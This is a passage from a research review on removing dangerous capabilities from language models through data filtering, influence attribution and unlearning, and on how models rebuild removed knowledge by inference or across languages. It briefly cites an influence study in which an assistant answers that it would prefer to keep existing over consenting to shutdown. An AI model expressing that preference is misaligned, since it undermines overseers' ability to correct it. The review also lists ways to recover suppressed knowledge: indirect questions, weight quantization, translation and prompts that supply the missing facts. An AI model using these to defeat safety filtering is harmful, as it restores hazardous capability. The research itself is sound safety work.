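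Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. In the version with the strongest effect, a classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software replaced each with a placeholder that the model didn't learn to predict. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

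Token filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size tested, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one, so they don't show that the larger filtered models knew less medicine than the smaller ones. Both methods lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, token filtering made the answers ten times less likely to be correct, and document filtering had a smaller effect.

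A document may be too large a unit for a forget set. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. A complete forget set of whole documents would have to include all those pages, and most of the deleted text would be English. SGTM is an attempt to deal with material that a document filter misses by reserving part of the network for the unwanted subject.

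### Whether choosing by subject is enough

Removing about 8% of the documents, chosen by subject, lowered scores on a dangerous-knowledge test to chance, while removing half the data, chosen by influence, reduced toxicity by only a third. The experiments' different targets may explain some of this difference. Virology has its own vocabulary and its facts are hard to guess, while rudeness can appear in any document. Selection by content can also fail when the target isn't confined to recognisable documents. In Rosser and Lee's tests, having a language model read each example for signs of the behaviour was by far the best method on planted data, but it did no better than random removal on most natural behaviours.

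The tests of filtering are also narrow. The blocklist in O'Brien and colleagues' study came from the same body of papers as the WMDP questions, so the filter was well matched to them. A skill that drew on other literature could have survived undetected. Some of the remaining score may not reflect knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false versions of the papers, the scores often went up, perhaps because the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

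WMDP mostly tests whether a model can recall facts. Filtering by subject may well be enough to remove facts, because a model can't easily work out the result of a particular experiment it never read about. Filtering may work less well for skills. In the cipher example, most of the skill came from general material and survived the deletion of every document about Vell. The filtered biology models did well when given abstracts in the prompt, which suggests that they kept such general abilities. Rathi and Radford's free-response test is some evidence that filtering affects more than exam scores, but that test also depended heavily on medical knowledge.

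Stronger models might need fewer facts to gain the capability. A reply to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* suggests that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, since a better one could work it out from the chemistry and biology it still knows. Even the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored far lower on WMDP biology than the open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. In the post, O'Brien notes that Anthropic also reported good results from filtering but that OpenAI's results were negative, and finds the two hard to reconcile.

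None of these experiments compared choosing documents by influence with choosing them by subject on the same dangerous subject. A fair test would remove equal numbers of documents by influence, by subject and at random, retrain several times for each, and test the models on practical problems as well as facts. If deleting by subject removed the model's knowledge of the facts but not its ability to solve problems, and deleting by influence reduced both, that would be good evidence that a search by subject misses some of the documents responsible.

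## Whether a capability rests on few documents or many

A search for the sources of a skill is much easier if a few documents account for most of it. To measure this, rank the documents in a corpus by their influence on the capability, I₁ ≥ I₂ ≥ …, and leave out those with negative influence. The share held by the top k documents is

C(k) = (I₁ + … + I_k) / (sum of all positive influences)

Dependence is *concentrated* if C(k) is close to 1 for small k, and *diffuse* if C(k) gets close to 1 only when k is very large. In the cipher example, three documents supply 70 of the 98 messages, so C(3) is 71%.

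Suppose ten documents each contribute a tenth of one skill, while a million documents each contribute a millionth of another. An attribution method scores every document with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.0001, and a developer deletes everything that scores above 0.001. That threshold is ten standard deviations above zero, so almost no harmless document exceeds it by chance, even among billions. The search finds all ten documents behind the first skill but none of the million behind the second. Lowering the threshold to zero doesn't help, because the search then flags only 50.4% of those million documents, along with half of the harmless ones.

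Averaging scores over a category, as Matlin and colleagues did, can still reveal a source spread across many documents. If the million documents make up a whole category, the error in their average score is a ten-millionth, a tenth of their average contribution. But if the category also holds 99 million harmless documents, the average contribution is no larger than the error.

### Influence in the models that Grosse and colleagues studied

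In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues found that, for a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of the text sequences they scored held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. If every sequence had equal influence, the figure would be 1%.

Influence is therefore far from even, but 1% of a pretraining corpus is still a very large number of documents. At 512 tokens per sequence, the length used in the study, Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens would fill about 27 billion sequences. If the same proportions held for Beam, a developer could delete the most influential 1%, about 270 million sequences, and leave 48% to 88% of the influence in place. Grosse and colleagues call their measure very crude. They suspect it understates the concentration, because it adds up many small positive scores that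 negative scores might cancel.

They also looked at how strongly individual sequences influenced the model's answers. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the model's answer by about 2.7. Across the eight prompts they plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together.

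The range of 12% to 52% comes from one model, so it can't show whether concentration changes with size. The kind of text that was most influential did change with size. One prompt asked an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant answered that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential sequences shared short phrases with that answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion, they included a scene from a novel about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert, which a keyword search for the subject would probably miss.

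### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the sources of factual answers with the sources of mathematical reasoning. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones with the steps written out. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose kinds of mathematics that the models got right at least 80% of the time, but each model got half of its factual questions wrong.

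Ranking the whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. "Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" therefore used EK-FAC to score a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, drawn evenly from across pretraining. For each question, it then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answer.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
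|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to a reasoning step in a sampled document ranked outside the top 500. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needed that sum. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps this way, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence there.

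If a model learns a procedure and applies it to new numbers, the same documents should matter for every question that needs the procedure. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the 5 million scores for one question and those for another. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. They also wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, such as one that gives the slope of a line and then asks for it. That question's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

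The next table counts the pairs of questions that correlated more strongly than any pair combining that type with an unrelated one.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the unrelated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
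| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Layout accounts for part of this. Two slope answers that differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89, while another pair with the same result but different line breaks correlated at 0.55. Ruis and colleagues think superficial similarity mostly explains the correlations for linear equations. The evidence for shared procedures is strongest for slopes.

Many of the influential documents taught the procedure. Among the top 100 for the slope questions, the researchers found seven that calculate a slope in code and 13 that give the formula. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied 50 to 62 times its proportional share of the top 50 documents for reasoning questions. Other code was about twice as common near the top as in the corpus. But code was also unusually common among the documents with the most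 negative influence, so one can't simply say that it helps.

Reasoning was more diffuse than factual recall only in that individual documents usually had less influence on it, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. In the larger model, however, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, so reasoning was more concentrated by the measure C(k). Ruis and colleagues suspect that this reflects noise, because the top document for the question with the steepest ranking was about a lunar eclipse. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. Whether a search with a fixed error can pick out a document depends on the absolute size of that document's influence, so procedures are harder to trace than facts in such a search.

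### Limits of the sample and the method

A small sample of the corpus can make a capability that rests on a few documents appear to rest on many. For example, if every slope calculation depends on the same ten documents, a sample of 0.1% of the corpus has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰) of containing any of them. If it contains none of them, every slope question would appear to rest on many weak sources.

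Ruis and colleagues consider this possibility and think it unlikely, because the documents they found were relevant, the scores agreed across questions, and models don't need rare texts to learn subtraction and multiplication. This reasoning is convincing for school mathematics, but less so for a specialised laboratory technique that only a handful of manuals explain.

The scores are also only estimates. In a check on fine-tuning data, the researchers removed the 2,000 examples ranked most influential, out of 8,000, and retrained. Accuracy on a reading test was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples. They didn't repeat this for pretraining because of the cost. Their main calculation left out the fine-tuning data and the weights in the attention layers. Sindlinger and colleagues object that such studies don't isolate the property supposed to matter, so a document may rank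 highly because it shares some other feature with the question.

The comparison between the two models may be the most worrying result for building a forget set. The models trained on the same data, but on 36 prompts that both answered, the average correlation between their influence scores was 0.02. Either the models relied on different documents or the scores are very noisy. In both cases, a list of documents compiled with one model would be a poor guide to the other.

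### Later evidence from retraining

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the sources of a procedure by retraining much smaller models. These had 86 million and 152 million weights and were trained on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, single sums, explanations in words, and traces of program code. The models trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that required the reverse order.

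The researchers restored the larger model to an earlier point in training, when it solved 17 of the 200, and continued training without one form of data. They ran each condition three times.

| Data removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random text and arithmetic | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The skill depended almost entirely on one category of data, which suggests that searching by category could work. But the worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format as well as the ability to calculate.

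Removing code traces made little difference, but code seemed to matter in another experiment. Models with 86 million weights were first trained on either code or web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then given identical arithmetic training. The model that started with code solved 130 problems, compared with 26 for the one that started with web text. Code seems to have prepared the model to learn the skill, so a search of the arithmetic data alone would miss that code.

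Lee and colleagues also scored individual blocks of text with MAGIC. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09), but the patterns by type of data repeated. MAGIC predicted the effects of retraining well over stretches of 100 training steps, but over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps the calculation overflowed. A version that limited the size of the numbers reached an LDS of only about 0.2. So MAGIC's success on fine-tuning data doesn't carry over to a search of pretraining data.

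Two other studies suggest that a model can learn a procedure from data on a very different subject. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, looked at fine-tuning data, which Ruis and colleagues had omitted. Their influence scores indicated that code examples helped with mathematics and mathematics examples helped with code. When they used these scores to choose a new mix of problems, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of only about three problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with abstract data generated by simple algorithms improves later training on language, code and mathematics, so a skill could come partly from data that has no subject.

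### Whether removing the rare facts is enough

A dangerous skill is likely to combine rare facts with general procedures, such as working out why an experiment failed. The facts are probably easier to trace to their source documents. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, altered its training data so that word overlap no longer revealed the source of a fact, and attribution then found sources better than text search did. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of advocacy on Wikipedia, the ten documents with the most influence on animal-welfare questions were all advocates' edits in each of five training runs. That search covered only 236 documents, about half of them advocates' edits, so it is weak evidence that attribution could find a few pages among billions.

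Documents that teach procedures are harder to list, even once found, because they also teach ordinary science. A chapter on interpreting failed experiments helps a student as much as an attacker. Deleting enough of this material to remove the skill would probably make the model worse at legitimate tasks.

This suggests removing only the facts. If a task needs both facts and procedures, taking away either should be enough. Suppose a task requires n separate facts, the model knows each with probability q, and it has the general ability to use them with probability g. If these are independent, its chance of success is

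g × qⁿ

With g at 0.9, q at 0.95 and ten facts, the model succeeds 54% of the time. If a filter works only as well as the one Sindlinger and colleagues used on Wikipedia, which left 60% of the known facts in place, q falls to 0.57 and the chance of success to 0.3%. Even a filter that misses most of the facts could stop the model from completing a long task while leaving the procedures in place, provided the model needs every fact and can't work out the missing ones.

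A user can supply the missing facts in a prompt or let the model look them up. With all ten facts supplied, the chance of success returns to 90%, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did use such material when given it. However, the user has to know which facts are missing, and a model that never learned them may not be able to identify them. A user who supplies eight of the ten raises the chance only to 29%.

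Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, found that retrieving ordinary documents often gave reasoning models little benefit on hard problems and sometimes made their performance worse. This is weak support for removing only the facts, because nobody had filtered the relevant facts out of those models' training data, and missing facts may not have been what held the models back. They then built a library of 32 million short procedures from other models' worked solutions. Supplying relevant procedures improved accuracy by an average of 8.9% over a method that used the same amount of computation without them. Procedures can therefore be supplied too, so a developer who managed to delete their sources would face the same problem.

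How much this matters depends on how people can use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model's searches and screen users' uploads, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. A forget set that is sufficient when the model answers from memory may be insufficient when the model can read the relevant papers, so anyone testing sufficiency has to specify whether the model has access to them.

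## Conclusions a model can draw from documents that never state them

A developer who deletes every document that states a dangerous fact may still end up with a model that can infer it. The model might form the conclusion during training, from hints scattered over many documents. It might remember the separate premises and put them together when someone asks. Or a user might supply the premises in the prompt. In that last case the training corpus contributes only a general ability to reason, so deleting more documents about the subject won't help. The other two cases depend on facts the model learned from the corpus, so deleting the right documents could in principle prevent them.

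In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion without the reasoning appearing in the prompt or the answer. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's prize. It could also have memorised the answer, and Evans accepts that we often can't tell, so many experiments use invented facts.

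### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) were the first to show, in *Connecting the Dots*, that a model can infer a hidden fact from evidence spread across many training documents and then state it. They wanted to know whether a model could recover knowledge that a developer had censored, and used the identity of a city as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

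The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, about 5,000 per city, each giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the labelled city, and they added noise so that the distances wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

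One distance only places the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, so no single document identifies Paris. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance can rule out one of them. If the distances are noisy, it takes more of them to identify the city.

The fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked which city the label stood for. When asked to choose a typical food of the place from a list that also included foods of neighbouring countries, they put 57% probability on the right one. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about names or food, and the models did not write out any reasoning.

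The other four tasks hid something more abstract. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

| What each training document showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips of a biased coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models revealed which coin they had trained on |
| One input and output of a hidden function | The function's definition | Mostly successful for simple functions, poor for more complex ones |
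| Outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how widely the evidence can be spread. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time.

Where models beat the baseline, the margin varied. Models that had learned two functions separately were only 6% better than the baseline at applying one after the other. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

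Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in a prompt and asked the same questions, without letting the model reason in writing. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on every task, and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums. So the fine-tuned models had probably inferred during training that the city was Paris, rather than recalling separate distances and working out the answer when asked.

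In 2024 the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge from documents that never state it, because this would require much more complex inferences. Their fine-tuning data also contained only relevant material, whereas in a real corpus the hints would be scattered among billions of other pages. But they note that pretraining data is more varied, which might help a model connect the hints.

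Later experiments have found the same kind of inference in other settings. In one that Evans lists, researchers trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions, using data that never mentioned risk, and the model then described itself as risk-loving. But a preference for risk is a fairly simple disposition, much simpler than a technical method with many steps.

### Recognising a behaviour from its description

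*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, two from earlier research and one of their own. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data had 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, and none of these showed a chatbot talking.

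In the first experiment, the prompt contained replies in the style of one chatbot, followed by a question about the model's name and behaviour. Only GPT-4o inferred a name, and only for Pangolin. After seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than it was with no examples. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

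The second experiment continued the fine-tuning on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. GPT-4o picked up this style more strongly if it had already trained on the descriptions. If dangerous skills work similarly, a document that demonstrates nothing could still make later training more effective. A developer who examined only the later training data would miss that document.

### Combining two facts without writing anything down

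Models that have to answer immediately often fail to join two remembered facts, though this ought to be easier than inferring a city from thousands of distances. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday or closest friend, but only about 1% of questions that joined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's closest friend.

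The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to 76%, even for those left out of the later fine-tuning. For people who had never appeared in such text, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine mixtures. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts without writing out the steps only if its pretraining data included facts in combination. If that were true in general, deleting a stated conclusion from the training data would be much safer than it appears.

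This finding probably doesn't hold in general, because the largest of these models had 774 million weights and the artificial text lacked the overlaps of real writing, where related facts often share a page. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) got better results by pairing an invented fact with a real one that the model already knew, such as who created the programming language Scala. Models then answered two-step questions clearly better than chance without writing out any steps. The researchers suspect that models store facts learned naturally in pretraining differently from facts added by fine-tuning, which would explain why two invented facts are so hard to combine. In 2025 experiments, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models can combine two or even three facts without writing out the steps, which Evans describes as a notable update.

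Besides, a user has no reason to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. If the model can recall both premises, it can write them down and then draw the conclusion. Failures to reason without writing therefore give little protection against a user who lets the model write. They matter more in cases like the unknown city, where the model would first have to recall many separate measurements.

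### Removed facts that can be worked out again

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard for removing a fact. Suppose a model knows that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. By the rules they use, it follows that Wyatt is Camila's child, so suppressing only that last statement achieves little. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts removed and R a set of logical rules. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. The model has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

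k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

One study tested four removal methods on four models that had learned about an invented family of 100 people. Each method could suppress the target fact, but it either left enough related facts to deduce the target or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with real-world knowledge, where tests that ignore related facts often greatly overestimate how well removal has worked.

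The answer also depends on how someone asks. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, turned single facts into six kinds of indirect question and tested six removal methods on three models. A chain question might ask which continent a person's country is in. An elimination question rules out the alternatives, and a backward question reasons from a false consequence to a false premise. The table shows how much four of the methods reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, as a percentage of its original level, so a larger number means more forgetting.

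| Removal method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. After NPO, accuracy fell by nearly three quarters on direct questions but by only about a quarter on backward questions. After RMU, accuracy fell more on elimination questions than on direct ones, so indirect questions don't always reveal more.

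These results are weaker evidence about inference than they appear. Indirect questions may be easier to guess. For example, someone with a French name is probably from Europe. The wording of an elimination question could also rule out every option but one. More importantly, much of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model. Rounding the weights to lower precision brought back 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed in the Llama model. A model that answers an indirect question may therefore be using the original fact rather than inferring it from others. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to retrain a model without any document that states the fact and then ask the indirect questions.

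### The argument that deletion cannot be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect deletion leaves a model able to produce forbidden content. They distinguish axioms, the basic facts in a model, from theorems, which it can derive from them. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer wants the model to be unable to reason about tigers. Retraining without any mention of tigers leaves "cat", "big" and "striped" in place, because the model needs them for other animals, and anyone can put the tiger back together. The argument runs as follows:

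1. The harmful content follows from knowledge the developer wants to keep.
2. A capable model can draw the inference.
3. Deleting every statement of the harmful content therefore doesn't stop the model from producing it.

The first premise holds for tigers because the example defines them that way. It is less certain for a skill that depends on experimental results, because however well a model reasons, it often can't infer from general principles the result of an experiment that nobody described to it. The argument is strongest when the hazard comes from combining well-known things.

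In 2024 the second premise was true only some of the time. Models named the hidden city in a little over half of their attempts and struggled with the more complex functions. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that had seen relations such as "a is less than b" only in training usually did better than chance at drawing the right conclusions, but not consistently. It also reports that asking in several wordings could bring out the correct answer. A user who can recognise a right answer may not need a reliable model. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give at least one success 88% of the time. Repeated attempts help much less where checking an answer is slow or dangerous.

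Progress since 2024 has made the second premise more plausible. Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, and writing it out avoids many of the remaining failures. But most of the evidence concerns short chains of simple facts, and a technical skill may need many steps, some of them uncertain. It is sensible to assume that a current model will succeed at short inferences from well-known premises, but long inferences need to be tested.

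Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild deleted knowledge from premises it remembers, but their informal definition of "ununlearning" covers only knowledge that a user reintroduces through the prompt. That narrower claim is easier to defend, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology abstracts they were given. Shumailov and colleagues' paper has no experiments of its own on whether models rebuild deleted knowledge from remembered premises. They don't rule out deleting the premises too, but they point out that this would damage permitted uses. They conclude that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

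*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on logical deduction. Retraining can remove the influence of identified documents, but it doesn't target "latent" information, the patterns a model learns across many documents. Generative models are useful because they produce things that were not in their training data, so a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him.

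This is a convincing objection to relying on the deletion guarantee, which doesn't cover what a retrained model can do. But removing documents can still reduce a dangerous capability. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology questions fell to chance, and Bogen and colleagues' argument doesn't imply that filtering had to fail. Developers need to measure how much a given removal reduces the capability.

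### Whether harmless premises belong on the list

Suppose a diary page mentions that a key lies under the oldest tree in the park, and a survey of the park's trees records that the oldest is a copper beech by the pond. Suppose also that a model trained on both documents names the beech as the hiding place 90% of the time, while a model missing either document does so 10% of the time.

A search for documents about the key finds only the diary page. Leave-one-out retraining finds both the diary page and the survey, since removing either lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points. But if the corpus holds a second survey with the same information, leave-one-out retraining misses both surveys, just as it would miss two copies of the cipher manual.

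The developer only needs to delete the diary page and can keep the tree survey for visitors. The choice is harder when every premise is useful elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues mention descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as a possible source of hints about a hazardous fact, and many legitimate users need those protocols. It makes sense to list a premise document if only a few documents supply the premise and deleting them does little harm. If the premise is common knowledge, deleting it would do a lot of harm, and any copy the search missed could undo the benefit.

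The case of the unknown city is even harder. Each of the roughly 5,000 documents about it is almost certainly redundant, so leaving out any one should make no measurable difference. An influence function might do better, because many small effects can add up. But it needs a question and the right answer to measure, so it can only find the sources of a conclusion the developer has already thought of.

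A search for "Paris" would find none of these documents, though a search for "City 50337" would find them all. Real hints wouldn't carry such a label. The training documents in the task with two unnamed functions didn't have one either, and the models still did somewhat better than the baseline.

A developer can also ask the model which facts support the one to be removed. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for relationships between Harry Potter characters. To remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it looks for chains of other facts that connect them, such as having the same father. It prompts the model about each person and also decodes the model's internal layers to find names missing from its answers. It then selects facts whose removal would break every chain it has found. The researchers accept that finding all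 the related knowledge is infeasible and that a single search can miss valid chains. The search also returns facts rather than documents, so the developer would still have to trace each fact to the documents the model learned it from.

The unknown-city data would be a good test for attribution methods, because the experimenters know every document behind the conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service, so they did not have the access to the weights that gradient-based attribution requires. Repeating the experiment on an open model would show whether influence scores rank the distance documents above unrelated text. Retraining without the highest-ranked documents would then show how many missed documents are enough for the model to still name Paris.

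## Sources in other languages, in code and in images

A search for "Vell" will find English pages about the invented cipher, but it will miss a Russian manual that spells the name in Cyrillic, a program that deciphers messages without naming the cipher, and a scanned page whose text nobody has extracted. A classifier trained only on English prose may miss them too, because its training data included no such documents.

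A model can still learn from these documents. Multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning in partly similar ways across languages, so a Russian page can in principle affect an answer in English. Most experiments study removal, such as whether a capability that a developer has suppressed with English text is also gone in Russian, rather than whether documents in other languages taught the model that capability. But these experiments usually begin by teaching a model invented facts in a chosen language, which also shows how far knowledge spreads from documents in one language to answers in another.

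### What a model learns from documents in another language

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, used TracIn, an attribution method that compares gradients at several points during training, to find the fine-tuning examples that most influenced a model's predictions in a given language. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) describes their measure as each language's share of the most influential examples. The models relied on data in several languages, and increasingly so as fine-tuning went on. Examples in other languages sometimes reinforced what the model had learned from the test language and sometimes added to it. This is good evidence that a search of English text alone can miss sources, but it comes from fine-tuning data, and a high share of the top examples doesn't establish how retraining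 without those examples would change the model.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on one language at a time and tested it in all five. The model scored between 82 and 99 out of 100 when the questions were in the language of the training data, but only 8 to 16 when the questions were in English and the training data was in another language.

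However, the model had learned much of the knowledge. When the researchers kept the questions in English but told the model to answer in the language it had learned the facts in, scores rose by 33 points for facts taught in German or Turkish, 20 for Russian and 11 for Chinese. The model could apparently recall a fact from an English question but often couldn't express it in English. A developer who tests only in English would therefore underestimate what the model learned from foreign-language documents, and a user with a translation program could obtain the knowledge those tests missed.

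Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them in languages with little text available for training. They fine-tuned three small multilingual models separately in each of 27 languages and measured the probability of the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised that probability by an average of 0.82 when both question and answer were in the language taught, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were in another language.

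These are isolated facts about fictional people. A technical method might spread further, since formulas and program code look similar whatever the language around them, but this is a guess. To test it directly, researchers could retrain a model without the foreign-language documents on a subject, then question it about that subject in English and in the languages of those documents.

### Whether removal in English reaches other languages

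Xiang and colleagues next gave the model a forget set with exactly the right facts, but not always in the language it had learned them in. The removal method trained the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". The table shows scores for questions in the language in which the model originally learned the facts.

| Facts taught in | Before removal | After removal in that language | After removal in English |
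|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning with an English forget set removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, a little of what it had learned in Russian, and nothing it had learned in Chinese. German and Turkish share the Latin script with English, and German and Russian belong to the same language family as English. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a shared script and a shared language family both help removal spread.

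Even successful removal mostly changed the model's later layers, which turn an internal representation into words in a particular language, and left the shared representation in the earlier layers largely intact. The researchers could recover much of the suppressed knowledge in several languages without further training.

Skow and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge remained by comparing each model with one retrained without the facts. If p is the average probability of the correct answers, the share of access left is

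R = (p after removal − p retrained) / (p before removal − p retrained)

To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had closed about 95% of this gap in the treated language. They tested RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
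| Removed in the treated language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed with the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Skow and colleagues report that removal was as complete as in the treated combination of question and answer language in fewer than 20% of the other combinations. The share of languages with at least 90% removed varied far more by method, from 18% to 71%. GradDiff's high share is partly an artefact, because a removal figure above 100% means that the model gave the correct answers a lower probability than a model that had never learned them.

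The percentages can also make the remaining knowledge look larger than it is. With question and answer both in another language, the model had gained only about 0.09 in probability before removal, so the 36.5% that RMU left is roughly 0.03. That average includes languages the model barely handles, and the remaining gain could be much larger in languages it handles well. Russian and Chinese were consistently among the languages where removal worked worst.

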